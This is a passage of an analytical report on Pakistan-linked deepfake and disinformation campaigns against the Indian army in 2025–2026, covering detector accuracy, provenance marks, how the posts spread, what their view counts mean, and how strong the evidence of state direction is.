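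Detectors have improved a lot since then. In November 2026 Selvarajan and colleagues reported that Neural Defend's detector, tested on the same collection, caught 79% of the fakes and wrongly flagged about 4% of the genuine clips. On clips from X, where most of the Indian fakes that BOOM collected first appeared, it caught 85% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the genuine ones. That makes it useful, but less reliable than in several laboratory tests, where it catches well over 99% of fakes.

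### Why accuracy drops

Social media platforms compress uploads, and users then download, trim and repost them. Each step can erase the faint traces that a detector relies on, or add new ones that look like signs of synthesis. Li and colleagues blame this processing for part of the poor performance they found. The processing seems to be a smaller problem for the newest software. Neural Defend's detector stayed above 99.6% accuracy under every kind of compression and phone transmission tested in one large laboratory study, and did worst on audio that had been compressed twice.

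Background sound reduces detectors' accuracy more. Chandra and colleagues retrained open-source detectors on part of their collection and found that accuracy was about 8% lower on clips with background noise and 18% lower on clips with music. Makers of fakes often add music, so they can easily exploit this weakness, even unknowingly.

Re-recording makes fakes even harder to detect. Neural Defend's detector caught 99.8% of cloned speech clips, but only 58% after researchers played them through a loudspeaker and recorded them again. A fake clip filmed off a television or phone screen may therefore pass as genuine.

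Short clips give a detector less to work with. Several of the detectors in these studies examine about four seconds at a time, and some of those seconds may be silence or applause. Chandra and colleagues found that accuracy was 35% lower on silent segments. A long clip isn't necessarily easier, however, if most of it is genuine. Selvarajan and colleagues tested recordings in which AI had replaced only part of the speech:

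| Share of the clip that was fake | Fakes detected |
|---|---|
| All of it | 99.97% |
| 50% or more | 95% |
| 25–50% | 65% |
| 10–25% | 27% |
| Under 10% | 4% |

This is a serious weakness in detecting fakes like the one of Dwivedi at IIT Madras, because one invented sentence in a two-minute speech would fall into the bottom row. An analyst could cut out the suspicious passage and test it separately, but would first have to suspect the right passage, and the resulting clip might be very short.

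### Hindi and other Indian languages

Developers have trained most detectors mainly on English. *Inside India's Attempt to Tame Deepfakes* (Shaikh, 2025) reported that detection tools don't perform consistently across languages. *Evaluating Pre-trained Speech Encoders for Spontaneous Speech Detection* (Rai, Kumar J and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which two widely used detectors had equal error rates above 50% in most Indian languages, compared with under 1% on a standard English test. Li and colleagues give Hindi results for three of their 11 detectors, which had equal error rates of 37%, 43% and 47%.

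Detection may depend on accent as well as language, and senior Indian officers often speak in English. Kumar, Verma and More (2025) recorded 50 English-speaking Indians for *IndieFake Dataset* because they thought detectors trained on existing collections struggled with South Asian speech.

Detection is unreliable partly because detectors mostly recognise speech from the generators they were trained on. Rai and colleagues trained a classifier on genuine Indian speech and fakes from a single generator. It caught less than 8% of the fakes from two generators that were not in its training data. When they trained it on fakes from four generators, it caught 51% of them and wrongly flagged about 1% of genuine speech. They kept the amount of fake speech in the training data the same, so the improvement came from the variety of generators. Anyone making deepfakes, however, can switch to a new generator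 whenever one comes out.

Neural Defend's detector did far better on Hindi. It missed only 4 of 205,938 laboratory fakes, but that collection contains no genuine speech, so a program that called everything fake would have got a perfect score. In a more informative test on circulated Hindi clips, the detector caught 79% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the genuine clips. If this holds up, Hindi is no longer a special problem for the best software. But Hindi makes up only a small part of Li and colleagues' collection, and good results in one language don't guarantee them in another. In a different test, the same detector wrongly flagged 22% of genuine Polish speech, compared with less than 5% in each of seven other languages.

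### How often is a flag right?

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the clips it flags, because genuine clips are so much more common than fakes. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a platform scans 10,000 clips, of which 1% are fake, with a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine clips. It would flag 90 fakes and 495 genuine clips, so about 85% of its flags would be wrong.

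- There are 100 fakes, and the detector catches 90.
- There are 9,900 genuine clips, and it wrongly flags 495.
- It flags 585 clips in total, of which 90 are fake, so about 15% of its flags are right.

Now suppose fact-checkers use the same detector on clips that readers have sent in as suspicious, and half of these are fake. About 95% of the flags would then be right. A high score is therefore reasonable supporting evidence in a fact-check, but it would be a poor reason for a platform to delete posts automatically.

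If Neural Defend's results on social media clips replaced the invented ones in the first case, about 16% of the flags would be right. With its results for Hindi alone, about 73% would be. The software catches nearly the same share of fakes in both sets of results, so the difference comes almost entirely from the false alarm rate. A buyer who wants to scan everything on a platform should therefore ask about false alarms before asking how many fakes the software catches.

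Seven detectors flagged the cow urine clip, which is stronger evidence than a flag from one detector but weaker than seven independent tests would be. Developers often train their detectors on the same public data, so the detectors may share blind spots.

### The Deepfakes Analysis Unit

The Deepfakes Analysis Unit, a specialist organisation in India, tries to make up for these weaknesses with human judgement. The Misinformation Combat Alliance, an Indian group that works against false information, launched the unit on 25 March 2024, shortly before a general election. Anyone can forward a suspicious voice note or video to it on WhatsApp and ask whether AI made all or part of the recording. The service launched in English, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu, as part of a wider effort by Meta, which owns WhatsApp (TVNews4U, 2024). The World Economic Forum (2024) called the unit a "unique resource" in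 India.

Staff at the Deepfakes Analysis Unit run a clip through several detection tools, compare the results and examine the clip themselves. They can also consult outside specialists. The unit's *Who are we?* describes it as a bridge between fact-checkers and experts in detecting AI-generated material. This is useful because a fact-checker can find the original speech and knows how a particular general talks, while a forensic specialist knows which tools fail on noisy audio and can isolate the relevant part of a clip.

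It is hard to say how accurate this kind of work is. The best evidence comes from the people who labelled Chandra and colleagues' collection using similar methods. They searched for the original source, checked whether it was trustworthy, and then looked for signs of manipulation. They never labelled a clip on the basis of detectors alone. The team leader reviewed a sample of their work and disagreed with about 7% of the video labels and 8% of the audio labels, mostly over whether to call a clip "unknown". Chandra and colleagues concluded that a good detector should be able to reach at least 90% accuracy. However, the review measured agreement rather than accuracy, and two people who trust the same misleading sign will agree and both be wrong.

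An analyst can answer "unknown", which is an advantage over software that always returns a verdict. But an analyst may need hours for a clip that a detector can score in seconds.

### Provenance records and watermarks

Another approach is to mark files when cameras or AI tools create them, so that nobody has to guess their origin later. One such mark is a provenance record, a signed history attached to the file. Shaastra, a magazine published by IIT Madras, describes the best-known version, Content Credentials. The camera adds a digital signature when it takes a picture or video, and editing software adds another with each change. Anyone can then check where the file came from and how it was changed. If someone alters the file without recording the change, the signature no longer matches.

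A watermark is a mark in the picture or sound itself. It can be a visible logo or a pattern that people don't notice but software can read. Some AI companies add watermarks to whatever their tools generate.

If someone plays a clip on one screen and records it with another device, the new file will not have the original provenance record. It could even carry a valid new record, correctly certifying that a phone recorded the video on that date. An invisible watermark is more likely to survive because it is in the picture or sound, but cropping, noise and compression can weaken it.

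The other gap is that many tools add no mark. People can run freely available models on their own computers and remove any step that adds one. Paid services don't always add a visible mark either. Shykula and colleagues used a paid platform to obtain clips from four commercial video generators, and none of the clips had a visible watermark, though they may have contained invisible ones.

An unmarked file could therefore be a fake from a tool that adds no mark, or a real video shot on a phone. Lin and colleagues worry that labelling schemes will make this worse, because viewers used to labels on AI content may assume that unlabelled content is real.

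Provenance records are more promising for proving that footage is genuine. If ANI or the Army signed its footage, a fact-checker could confirm within seconds that a clip was the original, and an altered copy would fail the check or have no record. This would speed up the method that already worked for the four autumn deepfakes. It would do little about genuine footage with a false caption, like the old drill video.

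## How did the posts spread, and whom did they reach?

In the public claim reported by Amar Ujala, the agencies described little of the network's method beyond its use of Hindu names. How the accounts got their 2.8 million views can only be inferred, mostly from a network on X that BOOM investigated in December 2025. Unnamed Indian officials also described the methods of Pakistani accounts in 2026, but did not link those descriptions to the November network.

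### From a false persona to real users

Such networks usually start by creating fake Indian personas. *How AI-Driven Deepfakes Are Fueling Disinformation Against India On X* (Rebelo, Alphonso and Chowdhury, 2025), BOOM's report on the earlier network, names three: @akrittisharma, @TaraSharma02 and @Kussikhuelafn. Their profiles displayed the Indian tricolour and political slogans, but X's location data placed them in Pakistan.

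This is the only step the agencies have publicly described for the November network. The two handles the Army tagged in October over the rumour about General Seth, @indiantiwari01 and @Diksha_sharma03, follow a similar pattern, with a common Hindu surname and two digits. Many genuine accounts have names like these, which presumably makes such handles look credible.

Next, one account posts the false claim. Rebelo and colleagues identified four accounts that repeatedly appeared as sources of AI-altered videos: @InsiderWB, @Baba_Thoka, @Hawkss_eye and @abubakarqassam. @Baba_Thoka posted the fake about cutting the number of non-Hindu soldiers. A fifth account, @Mushk_0, posted four deepfakes about Sonam Wangchuk's supposed death. The accounts could post quickly. The fake of the air force chief criticising the Tejas fighter was on X within hours of the crash.

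Those five handles were the best-known sources of the videos in BOOM's network, and none is a Hindu personal name like Tara Sharma. If the November network worked the same way, a list of accounts with Hindu names could leave out some of the most important ones.

Other accounts then reply to the post and repost it, which makes it look popular and can also bring it a larger audience. *Conflict in the Age of Algorithms* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation, explains that platforms rank posts partly by reposts and watch time. BOOM saw accounts with no obvious connection to one another acting in sync and reposting rapidly. The closest parallel from the autumn of 2026 is the forged order about Lieutenant General Balbir Singh, the corps commander in Kashmir. Chouhan reported that, according to the Army, several accounts had posted identical material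 about the order within two hours.

The amplifying accounts that BOOM describes also posted in support of Pakistan's army and the Pakistan Muslim League-Nawaz, a political party, so an Indian who looked at their profiles would probably have become suspicious. Their followers were presumably mostly Pakistanis, so some of the amplification may have reached people who already disliked the Indian army.

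The next step, when real Indian users join in, matters most but has the weakest evidence. BOOM published no figures on how many did. X has made this hard to measure by putting its search tool, TweetDeck, and its data feed out of reach of most researchers and fact-checkers.

The accounts in BOOM's network often deleted a post after someone had exposed it, and a few central accounts periodically deleted their old posts, which hid their part in the campaign. X had also suspended some of the accounts or withheld them in India, so BOOM could not estimate the total number of accounts.

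Some of these accounts have lasted despite being blocked. By December 2025 X had either withheld @InsiderWB in India or suspended it, yet the Army blamed that account for the cow urine video in October 2026. Perhaps X had restored the account. If X was still hiding it from users in India, the video must have reached most Indians through copies posted by others, and the views on the original post came mainly from abroad.

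Operators have good reason to keep using old accounts, which already have followers. Officials also described such reuse on 1 August, when they told Nanjappa that accounts that had been posting deepfakes about the Army two weeks earlier were now posting them about Modi.

### What officials described in the autumn of 2026

Between 17 September and 20 October, within the period covered by the November finding, Vicky Nanjappa published four articles for IANS on how the ISI spreads its material. Nanjappa relied on unnamed officials and did not name any accounts.

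*'Whack-a-mole' tactic fuels Pak-backed multi-layered disinformation campaign* (Nanjappa, 2026) describes the method most fully. An operator creates a primary account, then scores of others that interact with its posts and with one another. Genuine users notice the activity and join the conversation. Once friends and relatives share the story in private chats, people focus on who shared it and forget to ask where it started.

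According to the same officials, the operators also ran channels on WhatsApp and Telegram. They used what the officials call "informational smurfing", which means posting the same story in scores of small chat groups at once so that it seems to be everywhere. The term comes from money laundering, where criminals split a large sum into many small deposits.

The first half of this account is believable because it closely matches what BOOM saw on X ten months earlier. The part about chat groups has no independent support. An official said that encryption keeps fact-checkers and moderators from seeing the messages. That is true of private WhatsApp chats, but anyone can read public channels on either service, so the agencies could at least have named a few.

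Officials also said that the posts circulated most in Jammu and Kashmir and in Punjab, and that the operators had chosen places that Modi's party did not govern. The claim of deliberate targeting is hard to assess because an ordinary post on X cannot be restricted to one Indian state, though operators could target a state with paid advertising or local chat groups. Both places border Pakistan, so the posts may have circulated more there simply because people take more interest in news about the Army.

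Nanjappa's article of 14 October, on the 5,000 accounts supposedly created in two weeks, reports that the ISI recruits people in several Pakistani towns, gives them the material and tells them to tag users in other countries. The officials worried most about speed. They said that fact-checkers have few followers and that people in small towns may not see a correction for days. Their example was a false report that Delhi police had opened fire and injured Rahul Gandhi, the leader of the opposition. They feared that his supporters in other cities, unable to see what was happening in Delhi, would take to the streets.

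Five thousand accounts in two weeks is about 360 a day. The count is a poor measure of reach because a new account with no followers may have no audience. The officials gave no view figures for these accounts.

The other two articles are about paid creators. In September an Intelligence Bureau official said the ISI was offering unemployed young Indians salaries of 20,000 to 30,000 rupees to make videos on sensitive subjects. The recruiters placed ordinary job advertisements on social media and told recruits to work alone. Nanjappa (2026) adds in *After terror infiltration, ISI turns to Indian content creators for digital campaign* that the recruiters had hired only "a handful" in the first phase. As the official described it, most of this content could pass for ordinary criticism of the government. Only evidence of payment or instructions could distinguish a recruit from a genuine critic,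 and the article mentions no bank records, messages or court case.

By 20 October, the officials' account had changed. According to Nanjappa (2026), *ISI shifts propaganda playbook, uses foreign influencers to evade Indian agencies*, the ISI was now looking for influencers in countries such as Britain, Canada and Australia, and rewarding them with cash and lavish trips. Officials said the ISI had changed its approach because Indian agencies had arrested scores of Indian influencers since Operation Sindoor, and audiences had learned to dismiss Indians who promoted such views. This is hard to reconcile with the September article, according to which the ISI had only just begun hiring Indians because they would attract less attention. The ISI might be recruiting both Indians and foreigners, but the officials' confidence in each explanation should make readers cautious about both explanations.

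Officials have also given different accounts of when videos are deleted. In July they told IANS, in a report carried by Prokerala, that accounts deleted misleading videos after a few hours, which made the videos' origin harder to trace. The foreign influencers are supposedly under orders to remove their videos after 15 days to a month. BOOM saw deletions after exposure. These could be three separate practices, and nobody has publicly documented any of them for the November network.

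### What 2.8 million views amounts to

The network's reach looks smaller when measured per day or per account than per claim. Each claim averaged about 100,000 views, but the total comes to about 42,000 views a day over the 67 days. Divided among 100 accounts, the total is about 28,000 views per account, or some 420 a day.

The meaning of these numbers depends on how the platform counts a view. The agencies named no platform, but X is a reasonable guess because the earlier network was there. According to X's *About view counts*, a post gets a view whenever a logged-in user sees it, whether in the main feed, in search results or on a profile page. The user doesn't have to follow the account, click on anything or believe the post. Someone who sees the post on a computer and then on a phone counts as two views. X's developer documentation also defines the figure as the number of times a post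 appeared on a screen, not the number of people who saw it.

The operators' own views of the posts also count toward the total. For example, if 100 accounts each posted all 28 claims, and each account's operator looked at every post in the network once, the 2,800 posts would get 280,000 views from the operators alone, a tenth of the reported total. If the network made only 28 posts altogether, the operators would add just 2,800 views. Without the number of posts, there is no way to tell which case is closer to what happened.

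The total could also include views from advertising. X shows view counts on promoted posts, and officials say large sums go into promoting the foreign influencers' videos. Nobody has said whether the November accounts paid for promotion.

Video views can also be overcounted. X counts them separately and pools them across all posts that contain the same video, so adding up the figures shown for each post would count the same views repeatedly. A video with 50,000 views that appeared in ten posts would come out at 500,000. The agencies may have avoided this mistake, but they have not explained their method.

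Other errors make the view counts too low. The counts exclude views of posts embedded in news websites and of downloaded copies seen on WhatsApp. If an account deleted a post before the agencies recorded its views, those views are probably missing too.

Some of the views may have come from outside India. Pakistan restored access to X in May 2025 after a long ban, according to Khan and colleagues, so Pakistani users can contribute to the total. The network BOOM described also trolled the Afghan Taliban, which suggests that its audience was not only Indian. Fact-checkers, police officers and the intelligence agencies would also have added a few views.

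BOOM cites an estimate of 22.17 million X users in India in October 2025. Even if each of the 2.8 million views had come from a different Indian user, the network would have reached only about one in eight of them over more than two months, or around 0.2% of India's population.

Comparisons with the fighting in May 2025 make the figure look smaller still. ISD's *Missiles and misinformation* (2025), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, gives view counts for single posts on X:

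| False post | Side it favoured | Views |
|---|---|---|
| Footage of a plane crash in Philadelphia, shared as an attack on Karachi port | India | 2.9 million |
| Montage with a video-game clip, from a Pakistani government account | Pakistan | 2.4 million |
| Claim that the whole of Karachi port was "in ashes" | India | 2 million |
| Deepfake of Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two jets | India | 824,800 |
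| Deepfake of Donald Trump threatening to "erase Pakistan" | India | 793,300 |
| Old photo of a crashed Indian jet | Pakistan | 611,300 |

The first of these posts had slightly more views than the agencies reported for all 28 claims together. Other posts from that month had even more. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a Washington think tank, examined 427 false or misleading posts on X, some of which had almost 10 million views, according to *Disinformation spread to mainstream channels in what experts call deliberate 'informational warfare'*. (The Economic Times' *Operation Social Media* puts the number of posts at 437, including 179 from verified accounts.) RNZ (2025) reported that an AI-generated image of Rawalpindi's stadium in ruins also drew millions of views.

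This comparison is a little unfair to the agencies, because researchers pick out the most popular posts and people follow the news more closely during a war. A comparison with other fakes from 2026 would be better, but few figures are available. Anika K's fact-check of the Rajnath Singh video, for example, calls it viral without giving a number.

The views could also be very unevenly spread around the average of 100,000. If one of the 28 claims had 2 million views, the other 27 would have averaged fewer than 30,000 each. A split like this is quite likely, since views on social media tend to be concentrated in a few posts. The most popular post of the Pakistani spokesman's deepfake had more than twice as many views as the second most popular. The agencies could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the view count for each claim.

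### Do deepfakes and covert campaigns change minds?

Views measure exposure, and the best evidence on how exposure affects people comes from other countries. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (*Nature Communications*, 2023) studied Russia's covert campaign on Twitter (now X) before the 2016 American election. They surveyed about 1,500 Americans more than once during the election campaign and matched the answers to the posts in each person's Twitter feed. 1% of the users, mostly strong Republicans, accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian accounts. Everyone saw far more posts from ordinary news organisations and politicians than from these accounts. The study found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

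If the November network's audience was like that of the Russian accounts in 2016, a small number of heavy users who already distrusted the government saw most of the posts. The comparison is imperfect because the Russian accounts posted few if any convincing deepfakes. A survey of this size could also miss a small effect.

Deepfakes fool people, but perhaps no more than false stories in audio or text do. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (2025), Barari, Lucas and Munger presented 5,750 Americans with invented political scandals in different forms. Up to half of them found the deepfake videos credible. About as many believed the same stories as audio or text, and the videos did not provoke stronger feelings about the politician. This supports the earlier suspicion that the plain-text rumour about General Seth could do as much damage as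 the deepfakes of him. But video-generation tools have improved since those experiments, so current deepfakes might be more convincing.

Barari, Lucas and Munger also asked people to tell real political videos from deepfakes. Party loyalty strongly affected how accurately they judged the real videos, but not the fakes. This is probably because people are reluctant to accept a genuine clip that embarrasses their own side, and the existence of deepfakes gives them an excuse to reject it.

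Deepfakes may more often cause doubt than false belief. Vaccari and Chadwick, in *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), showed 2,005 people in Britain versions of a well-known deepfake in which Barack Obama insults Donald Trump. Only about 16% believed that Obama had said it, while about a third were unsure. Those who were unsure also trusted news on social media less. Players of Müller and Choong's listening game recognised fewer genuine recordings than players had in 2021, which also suggests doubt. Neither study followed people for long enough to show that deepfakes cause lasting distrust.

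Politicians can try to exploit this doubt by dismissing real evidence as fake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested this tactic on more than 15,000 American adults in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025). Politicians who falsely called a scandal misinformation won back some support among people who had read about it, but little among people who had seen it on video. Most of the experiments took place before convincing deepfakes were common, so video may no longer offer the same protection.

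All these studies measure average opinion, while Indian officials say they are worried about riots. A rumour could send fifty people into the street without changing the average. In 2018, mobs in India killed more than 20 people after false rumours about child kidnappers spread, largely on WhatsApp. There is no sign that Pakistan was involved in those rumours, but they are a good reason not to assume a small audience is harmless.

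### Effects in India

No one has publicly traced an act of violence in India to a post from the November network or the earlier one that BOOM described. Officials told Nanjappa that false reports from one protest could set off chaos in another city, but they did not name a city where this had happened.

There is also no clear case of an Indian news organisation reporting one of the autumn fakes as true. It could happen, because Indian television has repeated false claims from social media before. In May 2025 at least 10 Indian news channels falsely reported an attack on Karachi port, a claim ISD traced to widely shared posts on X. Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty* also found that many of that month's falsehoods reached television. But the Karachi story described an Indian victory, and a Hindu nationalist account had posted one of its most popular versions. A patriotic channel has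 much less reason to broadcast a fake in which an Indian general admits defeat.

The posts' effect on officials' time is the easiest to document. The Army's fact-checkers responded to at least five of the seven autumn claims described earlier, and to others. They also had to deny that the Army was cracking down on the Cockroach Janta Party, according to IANS's *Indian Army debunks claims of Pakistan-linked account about Chinese soldiers in Arunachal* (2026). (That article dates the Bengaluru drill in the Chinese soldiers video to May 2026, while Jagran dated it to 2016.) *Operation Fake News* (Deshpande, 2026), in the magazine Open, reports that by July fakes of the armed forces had become frequent enough for the heads of the government's media arms to hold regular meetings about them.

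Private citizens have had to respond too. Sonam Wangchuk's wife, Gitanjali Angmo, told BOOM that she had visited him on the day the videos of his supposed death appeared.

A denial can also spread a rumour. The Army's denial of the rumour about General Seth repeated the story in detail, and IANS sent the denial to news outlets across the country. If the original posts had only a few thousand views, more people may have learned of the rumour from the denial than from the accounts, though those readers also learned that it was false.

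The effect on trust in genuine video is harder to see, but there was a hint of it during the July protests, when officials found nearly 20 videos of people in army uniform criticising the government. Prokerala reported that the uniforms had no name tags or insignia and that investigators were struggling to identify anyone. The agencies suspected the videos were fake, and they may well have been right, given how many deepfakes BOOM found that month. But a real soldier who had removed his name tag to avoid being punished for complaining would have looked much the same.

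## How strong is the evidence that the Pakistani state was behind the network?

The agencies have published no evidence about who ran the November network. Fact-checkers have examined similar accounts since 2025. Their work gives good reason to think that people in Pakistan ran many of them, and some reason to think those people worked together. The public evidence that the ISI directed them is weak.

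News reports tend to combine the claims that the accounts were run from Pakistan, that they were coordinated, and that the Pakistani state was behind them, but each can be true without the next. A student in Lahore who makes deepfakes alone is in Pakistan but isn't part of a network. Fifty friends who agree to post the same video at the same time are coordinated, even if no government knows about them.

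| Claim | What would establish it | Published on the November network | Known of earlier accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in Pakistan ran the accounts | Months of login records from the platform | The agencies' word | X placed many of them in Pakistan |
| The accounts worked together | Shared devices or operators, or identical posts too close in time to be chance | The agencies' word | Fact-checkers describe synchronised posting but have published little data on it |
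| The ISI directed them | Payments, instructions, or accounts traced to ISI staff | The agencies' word | Statements by unnamed officials, and a few indirect signs |

### Kinds of evidence

*Attributing Information Influence Operations* (Pamment and Smith, 2022), a report for a NATO centre and a European one, sets out a widely used framework for identifying who is behind an influence operation. Technical evidence includes data such as IP addresses. Behavioural evidence covers how accounts post and whom they follow, and contextual evidence covers what they say and whom it helps. The framework also separates public evidence from evidence that only a platform or a government holds.

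Contextual evidence is the easiest kind to find and to over-interpret. Microsoft's *MTAC Attribution Model for Influence* (2024), which draws on the framework, uses context and behaviour together to indicate which actor might benefit from an operation. Here that rules out few suspects, because a deepfake of an Indian general admitting defeat would please both the ISI and millions of ordinary Pakistanis.

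EUvsDisinfo, a project of the European Union's diplomatic service, describes four categories of channel: official, state-controlled, state-linked, and those that systematically align with a state but cannot necessarily be attributed to it. On the public evidence, most of the accounts that Indian fact-checkers have named belong in the last category. Financial records are one way to prove a link to a state.

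Governments often get no further than that. In the EU's latest review of foreign information manipulation, investigators attributed 29% of incidents to Russia and 6% to China, according to the Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation. That apparently left about two-thirds without a named state, although the EU has a full-time team working on the problem.

*State Outsourcing of Information Operations* (Opinio Juris, 2025) also distinguishes identifying who ran an account from establishing that a state is legally responsible. Under the usual rule, a state is legally responsible for private people's conduct if they acted on its instructions or under its direction or control. Encouragement, one meaning of the Hindi phrase *shah par* used in Amar Ujala, would probably not be enough.

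### Did people in Pakistan run the accounts?

Most of the public evidence on this comes from "About this account", a panel that X added to profiles in late November 2025. It shows where an account is based, when it joined, how often it has changed its username and how it connected to X, for example through a particular country's app store. X infers the location from the account's "aggregated IP addresses", according to help text quoted by Social Media Today. Users cannot switch the panel off, but they can show a region instead of a country, so accounts in Pakistan and India can both appear as "South Asia".

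The location X shows for an account can be wrong for several reasons. A virtual private network, or VPN, sends a user's traffic through another computer, and X then sees that computer's address. Ortutay (2025), in *Elon Musk might have just accidentally revealed...*, notes that some internet providers also route traffic through intermediate computers automatically. Axios (2025) reported that X's own disclaimer mentions "recent travel or temporary relocation". Three NBC journalists found that the panel placed them in countries they had recently visited, according to Michigan Public's *X's new location feature sparks controversy, but is the data reliable?* (2025). X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said an update would make the feature 99.99% accurate, but outsiders could not check this. Some users also made fake screenshots of the panel, so a screenshot is less reliable than the live profile.

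Hiding an account's country isn't proof of bad intentions. X offers the 
option of showing only a region for people in countries "where speech has penalties", and Human Rights Watch (2025) objected that even showing the region could endanger users whose safety depends on anonymity.

However, these errors are more likely to hide a Pakistani operator than to make an Indian one look Pakistani. Someone in Pakistan who is posing as an Indian has a strong reason to hide their location with a VPN, while an Indian has much less reason to fake a Pakistani location unless the aim is to frame Pakistan. Nobody appears to have documented a case of that among these accounts. A "Pakistan" label on a profile covered in Indian flags is therefore fairly good evidence that the operator is in Pakistan, while a "United States" label on a suspicious account is weak evidence of where its operator is. The three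 false personas that Rebelo and colleagues found all had Pakistani locations, so they are among the better-supported cases.

NewsMeter, a fact-checking site in Hyderabad, published a longer list a month after the panel appeared. Alam (2025), in *Pakistan-linked social media handles target Indian institutions with warfare propaganda in 2025*, gives locations for 13 X accounts that the site had flagged in its stories:

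| Location given | Number | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 5 | @ShahzadYunasPTI, @PashtunWali79, @ItsSheherBano, @isb_vibe, @Mushk_0 |
| United States | 3 | @InsiderWB, @abubakarqassam, @Abbasshabbir72 |
| South Asia | 3 | @Baba_Thoka, @ShaykhSulaiman, @DukhterEAfghan |
| India | 1 | @MediaExpose_ |
| Unknown | 1 | @fake_burster |

Location alone places only five of the 13 accounts in Pakistan. Alam argues that most of the others are Pakistani too, but the argument is stronger for some accounts than for others.

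The evidence is strongest for @abubakarqassam. The account had appeared as South Asian and then as American, but it connected through Pakistan's App Store. An app store's country normally depends on the settings of the user's store account, so a VPN would not usually change it. Darren Linvill, who studies influence campaigns at Clemson University, used the same kind of clue on accounts that posed as British and commented on Scottish independence. His team had long suspected Iran, and at least one of the accounts had connected through an Iranian Android app. Even so, the clue shows only where somebody set up a phone. A Pakistani who had moved to Chicago might well keep the old store account, and Alam's own table lists @Abbasshabbir72 as a Pakistani user in the United States.

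The case is weaker for @InsiderWB, which matters because the Army and fact-checkers have blamed this account more than almost any other. Its location also changed from South Asia to the United States. Alam mentions "Pakistan-linked indicators" for it but no app store. Across the full list, these indicators include Pakistani flags, posting patterns and agreement with Pakistani narratives, which are signs of sympathy with Pakistan as much as of location there. A few months later, The Quint's *How Pakistan-Linked Accounts Are Running a Disinformation Campaign Against India* reported that the account's location was not visible. The operator may well be in Pakistan, but nobody has publicly shown this.

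Alam suspects that the users of the three "South Asia" accounts were using VPNs, but they may just have chosen the regional setting. The account labelled as being in India is harder to explain. If the label is right, at least one of the accounts spreading this material was not in Pakistan.

The language in the deepfakes offers a few more hints. Besides the Urdu words in some voice clones, BOOM noticed that several deepfakes mispronounced the first name of Nitish Kumar, then chief minister of Bihar, as "Neetish". Anyone who watched Indian news would have noticed the mistake. But voice software often mispronounces names, and a careless Indian might have posted the clips anyway.

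### Did the accounts work together?

Two accounts that repeatedly post identical text within seconds of each other, on unrelated subjects, probably share an operator or a script. Similar posts on the same evening are weaker evidence, because both accounts may just be reading the same news. Most of the published evidence falls between these two cases.

The most specific evidence from the autumn is the Army's statement that several accounts posted the forged order about Lieutenant General Balbir Singh within two hours. However, that is long enough for ordinary users on X to have easily copied the first post. The exact time of each post would help settle whether they did, as would evidence that the same accounts had done the same thing before.

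Rebelo and colleagues had a stronger case, because they saw accounts with no obvious connection repeatedly amplifying one another. They wrote that the campaign had the signatures of a troll farm, an organisation that employs people to run fake accounts. Alam also concluded that the accounts were coordinated, because the same ones kept appearing with the same themes soon after defence news broke. Neither report gives the times of the posts or compares the accounts with ordinary Pakistani nationalists, who would also have posted about the Tejas crash within hours. Fact-checkers are also likely to keep watching accounts they have caught several times, which makes the same names turn up more often.

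Follower links are similarly ambiguous. It would be suspicious if 40 accounts all followed one another and almost nobody else, but supporters of the same party or army also tend to follow the same people.

Former account names can be much better evidence. In March 2026 Bier announced that X had found a man in Pakistan managing 31 accounts that posted AI-generated videos of the war in Iran. All 31 accounts had been hacked, and their usernames had all changed on 27 February to "Iran War Monitor" or something similar. It is very hard to explain so many changes on one day without a common operator. An outsider looking at one profile would have seen only that its name had changed, while X could compare all the accounts and presumably their logins.

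This man was in Pakistan and ran a coordinated network of false personas, but X did not accuse the ISI. According to IANS's *X exposes Pakistani operator running 31 accounts*, Bier replied to another user that "in 99 per cent of cases, it's just people looking to game monetization".

### Did the ISI direct them?

Facebook offered much stronger evidence in 2019, when it removed a network of pages that it had traced to ISPR employees. DFRLab's *Pakistan Army's Covert Social Network* examined that network. No comparable evidence is public for the Indian cases of 2025 and 2026.

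The direct evidence is what unnamed officials have told reporters. One told Nanjappa in October that the ISI used to create fake accounts mainly in Rawalpindi and Islamabad, which made them easier to trace, but had since spread the work across places including Sialkot, Peshawar and Rawalakot. This is specific enough to sound like real intelligence, but the list of places in Pakistan also includes Mendhar, and the well-known town of that name is on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. The official or the reporter may have made a mistake, or there may be another place with the same name.

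If the official is right about the new method, X's location panel will be little help in proving it, because the panel would show the same location for a recruit in Sialkot who posts what the ISI sends and a volunteer there who posts for free.

Indian bodies that spoke on the record in 2026 mostly made a weaker charge than state involvement. The Army and PIB Fact Check wrote of "Pakistan-linked" or "Pakistani" propaganda accounts. Prokerala's *Delhi Police warns of Pakistani social media campaign fuelling misinformation* (2026) quotes a senior Delhi police officer as saying in a July video message that "Pakistan is taking advantage of the current situation in India", but does not quote the officer as naming the ISI. Claims about the ISI came mainly from anonymous officials, who were cautious at first. IANS's *Deepfake Threat* (2026), dated 24 July, reported that the agencies only suspected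 the ISI was involved in the fake army videos. The agencies may have learned more by November, but they haven't said what.

People who believe the state backed the network also point to a Pakistani minister who followed one of the accounts. In November 2025 the account, PakVocals, posted an AI-generated video of the Pakistani journalist Benazir Shah dancing in a London club. Shah pointed out that the information minister, Attaullah Tarar, followed the account. Tarar called the video "totally unacceptable" and said he followed more than 1,900 accounts and did not condone this one's behaviour, according to Dawn's *Info minister takes notice of ‘fake’ video of journalist Benazir Shah* (2025). Another journalist, Asad Ali Toor, described PakVocals as a supporter of the governing party, the PML-N.

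A month later, International Business Times' *Pakistan's expanding use of AI deepfakes and state-backed disinformation campaigns* argued that the minister's follow suggested "high-level interest or endorsement", and that the incidents had the "explicit backing" of the Pakistani state. It left out Tarar's reply. It is an opinion article by Sarral Sharma, a doctoral student. A note at the end discloses that Sharma had been a consultant to the Indian government's National Security Council Secretariat. IANS's *AI-generated deepfakes surge on Pakistan’s social media to spark communal tensions* then repeated the argument as the finding of "a media report", without giving Sharma's name or background.

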